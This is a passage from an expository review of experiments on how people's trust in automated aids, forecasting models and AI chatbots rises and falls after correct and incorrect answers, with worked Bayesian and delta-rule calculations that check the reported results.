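The delta rule implies that an advisor will lose more trust by failing late than by failing early. *Recency Bias in Task Performance History Affects Perceptions of Robot Competence* (Luebbers, Tabrez and colleagues, 2024) describes an online study in which people watched six videos of a robot arm fetching furniture parts. The robot succeeded in two videos, partly succeeded in two and failed in two. One group saw the failures first, another in the middle and a third last. After a short, unrelated memory game, participants rated the robot overall on scales from 1 to 7.

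| Failures came | Average rating given after each video | Competence, recalled at the end | Trust at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3.46 | 2.93 | 3.68 |
| In the middle | 3.73 | 2.88 | 3.65 |
| Last | 3.61 | 2.01 | 2.59 |

Late failures lowered both final ratings by about a point. The ratings after each video did not differ reliably between groups, so people had judged the individual performances in much the same way, and the order affected how they combined those judgments. Luebbers and colleagues infer that averaging repeated ratings can protect a study from recency effects. That inference is sound for this purpose, but the repeated question was only about the video just shown, so the answers were never running estimates. In the vessel experiments, people did give running estimates, and the recency effect appeared in them.

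The ratings do not fit the delta rule perfectly. If a partial success counts as 0.5, a person who started at 0.50 with a learning rate of 0.2 would finish at 0.61 if the failures came first, 0.52 if they came in the middle and 0.39 if they came last. The first two groups should therefore differ, but their ratings were almost identical. The study analysed only 53 people, about 18 per group, so it could easily have missed a difference of that size. The small sample also means that finding no harm from early failures is weak evidence that there is none.

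Another possibility is that people follow the peak-end rule, judging an experience mainly by its most intense moment and its ending. The rule became known through research on painful medical procedures, which patients remember as less painful if they end gently. Wang, Lu and colleagues tested it with a system that recognised CAPTCHAs, the distorted characters that websites use to check that a visitor is human. The system made a run of errors early, in the middle, late or not at all, and its average accuracy was the same in all four conditions. A run of errors lowered overall trust, and trust was significantly lower when the run came late than when there was no run.

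This is good evidence that clustered errors reduce trust more than the same number spread out. A run of errors is salient even if no single error in it is. The evidence for the "end" half of the rule is less direct, because comparing a late run with no run mixes the effect of timing with the effect of clustering. A delta rule would also predict low trust after a late run. The two explanations make different predictions about an early run. Twenty outcomes later, it would barely affect the trust of someone with a fixed learning rate of 0.2, but it would still lower the trust of someone who judged by the worst moment.

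### Conflicting results on early failures

Studies of early failures have produced widely varying results. Rittenberg and colleagues gave people an aid whose accuracy either rose from 50% to 100% or fell from 100% to 50% over 300 trials. Trust declined in both groups. People who started with the poor aid performed better as it improved, so they were probably still using its advice, even though they trusted it less and less. Their declining trust may reflect a lasting bad first impression.

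In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) repeated the comparison with a more direct measure of reliance. Participants judged whether an image contained more blue or more orange squares, in a ratio of 51 to 49, saw the aid's recommendation and then gave a final answer. The aid's accuracy rose for one group and fell for the other, by 10 percentage points every 50 trials. The analysis included 80 of the 139 people recruited online. This time trust did not change in either group or differ between them. Reliance tended to rise with the improving aid and fall with the deteriorating one. The difference between these trends was significant, although neither trend was significant alone.

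These participants rated their trust every ten trials, so forgetting is an unlikely reason for the flat ratings. A better explanation is that they may have had little to learn from. As Holland and colleagues describe the trials, participants saw the aid's recommendation and gave a final answer without being told whether it was correct, and the images were so close to even that they could rarely have been sure who was right. A delta rule needs an outcome to update the estimate. Without one, the only available signal is whether the aid agrees with the user, which is a poor substitute when the user is often wrong. The researchers suspect that feedback would have helped people judge their own ability, which would have affected their trust.

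Reliance is more puzzling because it seemed to follow the aid's accuracy, which participants did not report noticing. They may have been more willing to switch answers when they were unsure of their own, and unsure more often when they were wrong. An accurate aid would then have disagreed with them mainly when they were willing to switch. Participants would have been distinguishing between individual cases, which does not require estimating the aid's overall accuracy. The study did not test this explanation.

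Results from outside automation are also mixed. Luebbers and colleagues cite an experiment in which people watched a Frisbee player's skills in improving or declining order. Early performances had more influence than later ones when people judged the player at the end, but order had no effect when they judged after each skill. In another study they cite, on imaginary hotel stays, bad events had the most influence when they came late, and good events when they came early. They also describe research in which people's first impression of a robot affected their trust in its advice even after it had malfunctioned. Late failures seem to usually reduce trust when people can see them. It is unclear whether early failures have a lasting effect, and the answer may depend on how long the poor period lasts and whether people get feedback.

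### What people make of a streak

A streak of hits might raise trust both because it means the advisor has a high success rate and because the successes came together. The belief that clustered successes are especially likely to continue is called the "hot hand", a term from basketball. The opposite belief, that a run of luck is due to end, is the gambler's fallacy.

In Powdthavee and Riyanto's coin-flip experiment, students were 28 to 31 percentage points less likely to bet on heads after it had come up two or three times in a row. Yet a run of correct predictions made them more willing to pay for the next one. They treated the coin as a chance device whose results would even out and the unknown predictor as having ability, though the predictions were as random as the flips.

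Between 72% and 89% of buyers, depending on the round, also followed the prediction when they bet, and in the last three rounds their bets were 27% to 51% larger than those of non-buyers. People who believed the predictions would be expected to bet more. A winning bet paid double, so a student who thought the predictions were 60% accurate would need to bet more than 50 tokens to justify the fee of 10. At a believed accuracy of 80%, a bet of 17 tokens would be enough. Some buyers gave reasons such as "The past predictions were correct." Students who did better on a paid test of probability were no less susceptible to the streaks.

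A long enough run of misses can also be useful, because someone who expects it to continue can bet the other way. After four misses out of four, 17% of the students who had not bought at the start paid for the last prediction, far more than after a mixed record. Buyers who had seen only misses were less consistent in how they used it, tending to follow the prediction in one round and oppose it in another. In the 2024 replication by Powdthavee and colleagues, runs of misses had a relatively weak effect on demand in all four conditions. Runs of hits had much the same effect as before, and in the original set-up 22% of students bought after only two hits and 27% after three.

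A delta rule would also make demand rise with each hit. From a starting estimate of 50%, a learning rate of 0.2 gives 60%, 68%, 74% and 80% after one to four hits. So the students' behaviour does not show that they treated a streak as special. Four hits out of four is both a perfect record and an unbroken run, and the experiment could not separate the two. Separating them would require records with the same number of hits in different orders.

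### The same record credited to an AI, a person or dice

*Hot Hands or Cold Bots?* (Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström, 2025) compared how people predict outcomes from an AI model, a person and dice. The researchers recruited 900 people online in April and May 2025 and analysed 810 of them, after excluding the fastest 5% and slowest 5% as planned. Each person saw 24 sequences of eight outcomes, labelled "success" or "failure", and decided each time whether to count on the ninth being a success. One group learned that the sequences came from an AI model's predictions of share prices, another from a person's predictions, and a third from dice rolls that had to beat a fixed but unknown number.

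The sequences were real and the same in all three groups. Before the main experiment, the researchers asked ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot to predict from five days of price movements whether an unnamed share would rise or fall on the sixth. They gave human participants the same task and simulated the dice. They then chose sequences that they could pair in two ways. Swapping successes and failures gave a pair with different success rates but the same pattern. Reversing a sequence gave a pair with the same number of successes in a different order.

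Success rate had a large effect on whether people counted on the next prediction. Half the sequences contained five or six successes and the other half two or three. People in the AI group were 56 percentage points more likely to count on the next prediction after a mostly successful sequence than after the same sequence with successes and failures swapped. The difference was 61 points for human forecasters and 30 for dice. A simple comparison found no reliable difference between AI and humans, but a regression using every individual decision found that people reacted slightly more strongly to the human record. People counted on the AI or the person about 20% of the time after a poor sequence and about 80% after a good one.

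The order of outcomes had almost no average effect for the AI. The test used 16 sequences with at least four identical outcomes in a row, and compared those with late successes to those with early successes. The average difference was close to zero for AI and for human forecasters. For dice it was −14 points, so people expected a run of successful rolls to end, consistent with the gambler's fallacy. In the regression, late successes made people slightly less likely to count on the AI's next prediction, with odds about 18% lower. Results were similar for streaks of successes alone. These averages don't suggest that people credited the AI with a hot hand.

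Participants also learned how many of their 24 decisions had been correct, then chose an AI or a human source for one last sequence. Some sequences had appeared more than once in the original data with different ninth outcomes, so Herold and colleagues could make the most common answers mostly right for some people and mostly wrong for others without lying to anyone. In the AI group, 65% chose the AI again after the favourable version and 47% after the unfavourable one. In the human group, only 25% chose a human again after the favourable version and 12% after the unfavourable one. The effect of feedback did not differ reliably between the groups, but most people in the human group switched to the AI after either version. The score reflected participants' own decisions about when to rely on the source, so it was at best indirect evidence of the source's accuracy.

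### Does it matter that people saw the whole sequence?

People in the vessel experiments gave the latest outcome too much weight, while people shown an AI's stock predictions gave it none. An obvious difference is that Herold and colleagues showed all eight stock outcomes on the screen together. Someone who can see six successes and two failures can count them and doesn't need a running estimate. When outcomes appear one by one, people have to remember something about the earlier ones, and a single figure that changes a little each time is easy to remember.

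The dice group's results conflict with the simplest version of this explanation. Those participants saw the same sequences in the same format and responded to order, so the format cannot have made order invisible or irrelevant. It may have removed the automatic influence of the latest outcome and left only people's theories about the source. For dice, people commonly believe that luck evens out. For an AI, some people may expect a good run to continue and others may expect it to end, in which case an average near zero would hide two opposite tendencies. An unplanned analysis slightly supports this. Participants who scored lower on a combined measure of reasoning tended to rely on the AI less after late successes, while those who scored higher barely reacted to order.

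The yes-or-no question may also have hidden some recency. For example, a person who started at 50% with a learning rate of 0.2 would finish at 78% after a sequence with successes in positions 1, 3, 5, 6, 7 and 8, and at 65% after its reversal. If that person counted on the AI whenever success seemed more likely than not, they would answer yes both times. At that learning rate, both members of every pair among the 16 sequences in the order test finish on the same side of 50%. A strong recency effect, with a learning rate of 0.5, would have changed some answers. So would a moderate one if people's answers were somewhat random, as real answers are. Still, the near-zero average is weaker evidence against moderate recency than it seems.

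Changes in the advisor's accuracy are a less convincing explanation. The vessel-sorting aid's accuracy changed often, which could have taught people to watch the latest outcomes, whereas each stock-market sequence was short and came from one source. But the two-kernel delta rule was also the best model for one group in the vessel experiments whose aid stayed at 75% accuracy throughout.

Nobody seems to have run the experiment that would settle the matter, which is to show people the same AI record either all at once or one outcome at a time and then ask for a numerical estimate of its accuracy. Until then, the vessel experiments are probably the better guide to chatbot users, who see successes and errors one at a time and rarely see them listed together. The experiments match chatbot use only loosely, though, because the students learned the correct answer within moments of every recommendation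 and received well over a hundred recommendations in a single task.

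## When one error outweighs a good record

Bayes' rule and the delta rule both imply that an error by a usually reliable advisor should lower a user's trust more than a correct answer raises it. Many researchers go further and claim that people react to failures more strongly than the evidence warrants, and that they judge machines more harshly than humans. If so, the woman with the tablets might drop her chatbot after one bad answer while keeping an accountant who makes more mistakes. Most experiments measured how far trust fell but not how far it should have fallen, though their published figures often allow a rough check.

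### Reputations among human advisors

*Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) reports three studies of how much weight people gave to advice and a fourth of how much they would pay for it. People gave advice less weight than their own opinions. They quickly formed a view of an advisor's quality and revised it asymmetrically, so Yaniv and Kleinberger suggest that a good reputation may be easier to lose than to gain. Research on impressions of other people has similarly found that bad behaviour usually counts for more than good behaviour.

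This asymmetry can be a correct response to the evidence. In the earlier odds calculation, a miss was stronger evidence than a hit when both possible advisors were fairly good, but weaker when both were poor. Someone who weighs evidence correctly would react strongly to both a good advisor's rare misses and a bad advisor's rare hits, while someone biased against failure would react strongly only to misses. Experiments with bad advisors could distinguish the two, but the main studies of how trust changes after each error used machines that were usually right.

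### Choosing the worse forecaster

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments with 2,367 participants in total. In three experiments, participants used application details to forecast how well MBA students had done. In the other two, they forecast where US states ranked by number of airline passengers. The algorithm was a statistical model the researchers built from past data, so the results are only indirect evidence about chatbots.

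The first experiment had 361 participants in four groups. One group saw how the model's forecasts for 15 students compared with the students' actual percentiles, another made its own forecasts and saw the same comparison for those, a third did both, and a fourth skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their pay for ten more students. They earned $1 for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the correct answer.

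In all four experiments that varied what people saw, those who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it. Seeing a human's errors did not significantly reduce how often people chose the human. Across the five experiments, 610 of the 741 people who saw both the model's and the human's results had seen the model do better, yet they were among the least likely to choose it. In the first experiment, the model's forecasts would have earned an average of $1.78, and the participants' own forecasts $1.38. In the airline task, human forecasts were off by nearly twice as much as the model's.

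Participants also estimated how accurate the forecasts were. For each forecaster, the table compares estimates from people who had seen no results with estimates from people who had seen only that forecaster's results.

| What people estimated | Estimate without seeing results | Estimate after seeing results | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's forecasts within 5 percentiles (MBA students, first experiment) | 47% | 28% | 18% |
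| Own forecasts within 5 percentiles (same experiment) | 37% | 27% | 14% |
| States the model would rank exactly, of 50 (larger airline experiment) | 30.4 | 15.2 | 6.0 |
| States they would rank exactly themselves, of 50 (same experiment) | 16.7 | 8.4 | 2.2 |

Even after watching the model make errors, these people overestimated how often it was right. In the airline experiment, seeing results halved people's estimates for both the model and themselves, so on this measure they judged the model no more harshly than themselves. Both estimates moved closer to the truth.

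Another measure does suggest an overreaction. In the same airline experiment, people who had seen no results guessed that the model would miss a state's rank by 5.1 places on average. Those who had seen both the model's results and their own guessed 6.5, although the model's forecasts they saw had missed by only 4.4. They judged their own average error almost exactly right, at 8.3 places. This result did not recur in the smaller airline experiment, where people who had seen both sets of results guessed 6.1 places for the model and those who had seen neither guessed 7.5. The model's actual average error there was a little over 4.

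People's choice of forecaster is harder to justify than their beliefs about accuracy. In the first experiment, people who had seen both sets of results estimated, on average, that the model would come within 5 percentiles of the actual result 37% of the time and that they themselves would 32% of the time. Yet across the experiments, most people who had seen the model perform bet on the human, as did most of those who were equally confident in both. Researchers who recorded only this choice could mistake a reluctance to rely on the model for a collapse in trust.

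Participants were also reluctant to use the model when the alternative was another person's forecasts, so pride in their own forecasts can't fully explain the reluctance. They rated humans as better at learning from mistakes and improving with practice, which might justify staying with a human for years. But the ten paid forecasts came without feedback, so nobody had much chance to improve. Having to use the model's forecasts entirely or not at all may also have put people off. The same team's *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018) found that people will use imperfect algorithms if they can modify them, even slightly.

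### Expecting a machine to be perfect

People may react strongly to a machine's errors because they expect machines to be flawless. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* calls this expectation a "perfect automation" schema and suggests that it gives errors too much weight in people's estimates of reliability.

Bayes' rule shows how one error could outweigh a good record. Suppose a user thinks there is an 80% chance that a chatbot never makes mistakes, and a 20% chance that it is an ordinary system that is right 70% of the time. The user expects it to be right 94% of the time (0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 70%). Ten correct answers in a row raise this to 99.8%. If the chatbot then makes one mistake, the user learns that it is the ordinary system, and the estimate falls to 70% regardless of the ten correct answers.

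A user who started with a uniform prior would have estimated 11/13, or about 85%, from the same ten hits and one miss. The user who expected perfection updated correctly, but their starting beliefs ruled out a very good, imperfect chatbot. So one error can outweigh a good record even when the user weighs errors correctly.

If this is what happens, people with the highest expectations should react most to errors. The evidence is mixed. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites an experiment with a simulated X-ray task, in which people who expected high reliability were more sensitive to changes in it. It also cites a warehouse experiment in which researchers told participants that an aid was 60%, 75% or 90% reliable. The aid was always 75% reliable. Participants who were told 60% or 75% underestimated its reliability, while those who were told 90% estimated it more accurately.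 High expectations seem to have raised their estimates, though no participants were told that the aid was perfect.

The airline experiment supports a weaker version of the idea. People who had seen no results expected the model to rank 61% of states exactly, which is well short of perfection but about five times the true figure of 12%. If users expect too much, a large drop in trust after the first few errors can bring their expectations closer to the model's actual accuracy.

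Dietvorst and colleagues also tested whether people choose humans because they hope for a perfect forecast. In the larger airline experiment, participants in every group thought the model was more likely than they were to be exactly right. Among participants who expected the model to be exactly right more often than they would be, 63% of those who had not seen its results bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had.

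### Trust after each hit and miss

Studies of automation have long found that trust falls quickly and recovers slowly. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, describe a 1992 experiment in which people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant for 60 trials. Their trust rose slightly while a pump worked and dropped sharply when it failed on trials 26 and 40. In a 2012 study, trust also fell sharply after one or two failures among 20 successes. Failures were rare in both studies, so each one was strong evidence of a problem.

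Yang and colleagues made failures more common. Their 75 participants viewed 150 pictures and then took 40 memory tests, choosing which of two pictures they had seen before. In each test, they gave a first answer, saw an automated aid's recommendation, gave a final answer and learned whether it was correct. Because there were only two options, this also told them whether the aid had been right. They then rated their trust in the aid on a scale that the researchers converted to 0–100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. Participants knew that it was imperfect but not how often it erred.

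| First answer | Aid's advice | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

To isolate the effect of the aid's advice, Yang and colleagues compared cases in which the participant's own answers were the same. When both answers were wrong, bad advice lowered trust 2.6 times as much as good advice raised it. When both were right, bad advice lowered trust 3.1 times as much.

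Those ratios are not excessive. If an aid is right 80% of the time, hits are four times as common as misses, so a user's trust stays level only if each miss lowers it four times as much as each hit raises it. The ratio needed is 2.3 for an aid that is right 70% of the time and 9 for one that is right 90% of the time. Participants' average reaction was therefore slightly too asymmetric for the least reliable aid and not asymmetric enough for the other two. Yang and colleagues found no significant sign that people adjusted the size of their reactions to the aid's reliability.

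After the last test, average trust was 57, 74 and 82 for aids that were right 70%, 80% and 90% of the time. The scale ran from "I don't trust it at all" to "I trust it completely", so a rating of 57 need not mean a 57% chance of being right. If the ratings were percentages, participants would have trusted all three aids somewhat too little, because a person who started from a uniform prior and counted every outcome equally would have estimated 69%, 79% and 88%.

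The clearest sign of bias was how people reacted to equally wrong advice. Participants whose first answer was right lost more trust if they then followed the bad advice (5.0 points) than if they ignored it (3.7). Yang and colleagues call this outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how things turned out. They illustrate it with a clinical system that makes the same mistake with two patients, declaring each at low risk of colon cancer. One insists on an examination that saves his life, while the other goes without and develops cancer.

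Surprise might explain part of the difference. Participants who switched to the bad advice presumably had more confidence in it than those who ignored it, so they were more surprised to learn that it was wrong. To rule this out, the researchers would have needed to ask participants how likely the advice was to be right on each test before revealing the result. Good advice, by contrast, raised trust about equally whether participants finished with the right answer or the wrong one.

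People also compared the aid with themselves, which Yang and colleagues call a contrast effect. Good advice raised trust by 1.9 points when the participant's first answer was wrong and by 1.2 points when it was right. Bad advice lowered trust somewhat more when the first answer was right, but that difference was not statistically significant. This comparison can make sense, since an aid that is right when the user is wrong is more useful than one that only repeats what the user already knows.

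### Wrong answers with high stated confidence

An error may damage trust more if the system presented the answer as almost certain. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) tested this with a simulated question-answering system. Participants saw 60 questions about made-up facts, each with the system's answer and a confidence percentage. They judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgement, and then learned the result.

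In the control group, the system was right about 70% of the time, and its stated confidence tended to be higher for right answers (45–85%) than for wrong ones (20–55%). Another group saw the same kind of answers, except that the system answered questions 11 to 15 wrongly with a stated confidence of 70–100%. After these five errors, participants bet about 5 cents per question, compared with 7 cents in the control group. They also judged 78% of answers correctly, compared with 89%, and their earnings grew by 4.0 cents per question instead of 5.2.

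A single error of this kind did not significantly reduce bets. In other groups, three errors lowered bets by an estimated 0.8 cents, five by 1.4 and nine by 0.9. The control group saw about 18 ordinary errors in 60 answers and still learned to bet more, because low stated confidence usually signalled that an answer was likely to be wrong.

In the last 20 questions, bets were still lower in the five-error group, at 5.3 cents compared with 6.8 in the control group. Dhuliawala and colleagues conclude that trust recovers very slowly, but it would also recover slowly in someone who carefully counted right and wrong answers. By question 15, a typical participant had seen about three right answers with a stated confidence of 70% or more, and five wrong ones. Starting from a uniform prior, that participant should have estimated that such answers were right only 38% of the time. The remaining 45 questions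 would have included about 12 more such right answers and no wrong ones, raising the estimate to only 72%. Participants also had no way of knowing that the bad period was over for good.

Bets also fell when the five unusual answers were right but had a stated confidence of only 10–40%. The drop was smaller but statistically significant, and earnings grew by 4.2 cents per question. Bets measure trust only indirectly, because someone certain that an answer was wrong could bet the full 10 cents against it. They show how well people thought they could judge the system's answers, which is harder when stated confidence doesn't match accuracy, whether the answers are right or wrong.

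### A severe error at the end

Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, varied how severe an error was and when it occurred. In September 2024, they showed 364 people 14 images each, along with the labels of a simulated AI classifier. Participants played either a military operator looking for security risks or a social media moderator protecting children from harmful images. The classifier made either no errors or one false alarm. The false alarm was severe or mild, according to ratings from 117 other people, and came first, last or at a random point. Participants rated their trust once, at the end, from 1 to 5.

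Trust was lowest after a severe error on the last image, at 2.72, compared with 3.35 after a mild error on the last image. But average trust across severity and scenario was nearly the same after an early error (3.11) as after a late one (3.01), which is little support for a general recency effect.

Freel and colleagues found significant differences between individual groups only in the military scenario, and all of them involved the group that saw a severe error last. This group's trust was 0.85 points lower than that of people who saw no error in the matching condition, and 0.91 points lower than that of people who saw a mild error last. These comparisons show that a severe error just before the rating reduced trust and that its severity mattered. Isolating the effect of timing would require comparing severe errors at the start of the military task with severe errors at the end, and the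 researchers do not list that difference as significant. The analysis of all the groups did find that the effect of severity depended on timing, but this result was no longer statistically significant when the researchers excluded people who had seen no error (p = 0.08).

The study is also weak evidence that people are less forgiving in military settings. In the social media scenario, people who saw a severe error last rated their trust 0.55 points lower than people who saw no error. The difference was not statistically significant, but with 16 groups of about 23 people each, the study could easily have missed a real effect of that size. The overall analysis found no significant effect of scenario.

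A drop of 0.85 points is about a fifth of the scale. Someone with a uniform prior would estimate the classifier's accuracy at 94% after 14 hits in 14 and at 88% after 13 in 14, wherever the miss occurred. The ratings probably reflected more than how often the classifier was right, since the drop looks too large for that alone. One participant wrote, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one." This person remembered the record and still distrusted the classifier, perhaps because the error had shown how much harm a mistake could do. As in the earlier pharmacist example, higher stakes can justify demanding more accuracy before acting on advice.

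Severe errors may also have been more obvious than mild ones. The raters judged how severe each error was, but not how easy the image was to classify. If the severe errors were more obvious, people could reasonably have treated them as better evidence of incompetence.

By contrast, Freel and colleagues cite an experiment with a companion robot in which severe errors reduced trust more at the beginning of an interaction than at the end. Their own participants' reactions also varied. One in the social media scenario thought the classifier was bad after it got the first image wrong, but later found it "surprisingly really good".

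### People who keep trusting after errors

Before they see an algorithm make mistakes, people often prefer its advice to a person's. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) called this algorithm appreciation. In their experiments, people moved their estimates further towards the same advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own.

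Algorithm appreciation is compatible with the findings of Dietvorst and colleagues. In their larger airline experiment, participants who had seen no results were more confident in the model than in themselves, by 3.75 to 2.92 on a five-point scale. Seeing the model's results mainly changed whether people would bet on it. Those who had seen them were still more confident in the model than in themselves, by 3.34 to 2.83.

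People do not always abandon machines more readily than humans. In Herold and colleagues' stock-prediction experiment, people who received unfavourable feedback were far more likely to stay with an AI than with a human. Freel and colleagues cite a study in which participants kept relying on an automated engine monitor after a simulated catastrophic failure.

For *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) recruited 68 clinicians, 59 of them nurses, in August and September 2025 to judge 21 short fictional cases. The researchers drafted a diagnosis and recommendation for each case with GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, and deliberately made 11 of the recommendations wrong. Clinicians accepted or rejected each recommendation, rated their trust in it from 1 to 7, and then learned whether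 it was right.

Half the clinicians saw case series A and half saw series B. Both series began with four right recommendations and two wrong ones. In series A, average trust fell from 5.04 on the first case to 3.21 on the last. In series B, it went from 4.80 to 4.32, with no downward trend across the cases.

Trust dropped steeply in both series at the first wrong recommendation (from 5.38 to 3.56 in series A). The clinicians gave that rating before they learned that the advice was wrong, so they must have found the recommendation itself less convincing, rather than reacting to its failure. Across all the cases, trust before any feedback was about 0.8 points lower for wrong advice than for right advice.

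Trust in the AI should have fallen after so many errors. Someone with a uniform prior would have estimated its accuracy at 83% after the four initial hits and at 48% after all 21 cases. If anything, the clinicians in series B reacted too little. But the ratings were of individual recommendations, so a plausible recommendation at the end could have kept the average up. The series also differed in their cases and the order of later errors, and only series B had a 45-second time limit. Any of these differences could explain why trust fell in one series and held in the other.

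The clinicians' decisions are further evidence that errors did not put them off the AI entirely. On case 17, when the AI was right again after a wrong recommendation, 25 of the 34 clinicians in series A and 28 of the 34 in series B accepted its advice. Over the whole study, clinicians accepted 568 of 680 right recommendations (84%), and in 26 of the other 112 cases they ran out of time before recording a decision. They also accepted half of the wrong recommendations (374 of 748), even though they had repeatedly seen the AI make mistakes.

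## What users infer from an impressive success

Most experiments on how errors affect trust treated one correct answer much like another. But the woman with the tablets started trusting her chatbot because it correctly answered a tax question that she would have expected only an accountant to get right.

An AI advisor's answer can impress users because it is exactly right when a rough figure would have been acceptable, or because the question is hard for people. Different researchers have studied the two cases, and their explanations have little in common. People may like exact answers for their own sake, but they treat a success on a hard question as evidence of what else the advisor can do.

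### The appeal of an exact answer

Suppose a woman asks two chatbots to estimate several tax bills. The first is always £20 out. The second is exactly right half the time and £60 out the other half. The second is less accurate, with an average error of £30 rather than £20, but it is the only one that ever gives her the exact figure.

Which one she prefers depends on how much worse a large error seems to her than a small one. Dietvorst (2025), in *Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions*, describes this with a penalty function:

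penalty = error^α

If α is 1, every extra pound of error matters equally and the first chatbot does better. If α is 0.5, the penalty is the square root of the error. The first chatbot's penalty is then about 4.5 every time, while the second's is 0 half the time and about 7.7 the other half, an average of 3.9. Anyone whose α is below about 0.63 would choose the second chatbot. Builders of statistical models often use an α of 2, which penalises large errors heavily and would strongly favour the first.

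An α below 1 means that each further unit of error matters less than the one before, a pattern psychologists call diminishing sensitivity. Dietvorst and Bharti (2020), in *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*, found it in nine studies with 4,820 participants. People chose the forecasting method they thought most likely to produce a near-perfect answer. Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?* describes an experiment in which participants would pay more to upgrade to a model with a better chance of perfection than to other models with the same average performance and expected earnings.

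In other experiments, Dietvorst and Bharti made the outcomes harder to predict. The algorithm still followed the best possible strategy, but it was less often exactly right, and participants increasingly chose their own forecasts. Even participants who recognised that the algorithm was better on average chose their own forecasts if they thought these were more likely to be perfect. This is the best evidence that people will accept a larger average error for a chance of being exactly right, and it may explain some algorithm aversion.

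In three of Dietvorst's later experiments, about 500 people each watched two models make nine or ten predictions and then chose one to make a prediction that determined their bonus.

| Model with more exact answers | Its average error | Alternative | Its average error | Chose the model with more exact answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact 8 times in 9, then 9 out | 1.0 | 1 out 8 times in 9, then 8 out | 1.8 | 87% |
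| Exact 6 times in 9, otherwise 3, 7 or 11 out | 2.3 | Never exact, 1 to 7 out | 3.2 | 87% |
| Exact 2 times in 10, otherwise 4 or 8 out | 4.8 | Always 1 out | 1.0 | 8% |

In the first two rows, the popular model also had the smaller average error, so choosing it was sensible by that standard. It was worse only if large errors counted extra. They did in the second experiment, where the bonus fell with the square of the error, and choosing the popular model cost participants about 6 cents on average. The appeal of exact answers has limits, since nearly everyone in the third row preferred a model that was always close but never exactly right.

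A fourth experiment kept the model's average error equal across two groups. Dietvorst asked 501 people to predict the output of an imaginary number machine 20 times, showing them a model's prediction and the correct answer each time. The model was always off by 1 for one group, while for the other it was exact half the time and off by 2 the rest. When participants then chose between the model and themselves for a paid prediction, 36% of the first group and 51% of the second relied on the model. Their own predictions had been off by 1.77 on average, and only 11 people had beaten the model. The exact predictions therefore led more people to the better choice here, but they would presumably have made a worse model more attractive too.

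How accurate an answer has to be depends on what the woman needs it for, so preferring exact answers can be reasonable. If she only wants to know how much money to set aside, £20 out is fine, and she can always rely on the first chatbot. If she has to enter the exact figure on a form, only the second chatbot is ever accurate enough, and only half the time. She would be misled if she needed only a rough figure but chose the second chatbot because she admired its exact answers.

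Memory could strengthen the preference. Dietvorst suggests that people may store past predictions in coarse categories such as right, almost right and wrong. If so, they might later remember errors of £60 and £600 in the same way. The experiments did not test this. They also used simple numerical models, so their results apply most directly to chatbot users who ask for estimates.

### Why a hard success seems to reveal more

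Most chatbot answers can't be measured by their distance from the right answer, and a success stands out because the question was difficult. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) describe the reasoning that makes such a success look important, which they call the ability model. It resembles the models that testing organisations use to score school examinations.

In the model, an advisor has a single level of ability for a whole subject, such as mathematics, and each question has a level of difficulty. An advisor is more likely to answer correctly if it is more able or the question is easier. The model also assumes that a correct answer to a hard question, or a wrong answer to an easy one, distinguishes able advisors from weak ones particularly well.

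Suppose a user thinks an advisor is equally likely to be able or weak. Suppose also that an able advisor answers 98% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones correctly, while a weak one answers 88% of easy questions and 12% of hard ones correctly. The table uses Bayes' rule to show how a single answer changes the probability that the advisor is able.

| What the user sees | Chance if the advisor is able | Chance if the advisor is weak | Effect on the odds that it is able | Estimated chance of getting another hard question right |
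|---|---|---|---|---|
| No answer yet | – | – | – | 31% |
| Easy question right | 98% | 88% | Multiplied by 1.1 | 32% |
| Hard question right | 50% | 12% | Multiplied by 4.2 | 43% |
| Hard question wrong | 50% | 88% | Divided by 1.8 | 26% |
| Easy question wrong | 2% | 12% | Divided by 6 | 17% |

As in the earlier odds calculations, the rarer outcome is the stronger evidence. Even a weak advisor usually gets easy questions right but rarely hard ones, so success on a hard question is better evidence of ability. Even an able advisor often fails hard questions but almost never easy ones, so failure on an easy question is better evidence of weakness.

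This is sound reasoning about people, provided that the same questions are hard for everyone. Applying it to an AI requires an extra step, because the user has to know which questions are hard for the AI. Dreyfuss and Raux propose that people fill this gap with what is hard for humans, which they call human projection:

perceived difficulty for the AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for the AI

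λ (lambda) is the degree of projection, which ranges from 0, where the user knows which tasks are hard for the AI, to 1, where the user assumes that the same tasks are hard for the AI as for people.

Projection misleads users when how hard people find a question does not predict whether the AI will get it wrong. Suppose an AI is either 90% or 60% accurate, regardless of how hard people find the question. Each correct answer, whether the question is hard or easy, should then multiply the odds that it is the more accurate AI by 1.5, as in the earlier calculation. A user who relied on the table above would multiply the odds by 4.2 after a correct answer to a hard question, nearly three times as much as they should. The same user would learn too little from correct answers to easy questions and too much from wrong ones.

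A new user knows little about how an AI works, and human performance is a familiar place to start. Dreyfuss and Raux do not claim that this projection is irrational. Someone who assumed nothing and learned how well the AI answered each kind of question separately would avoid the error but might take much longer to discover that the AI was useful.

### What people expected of ChatGPT in mathematics

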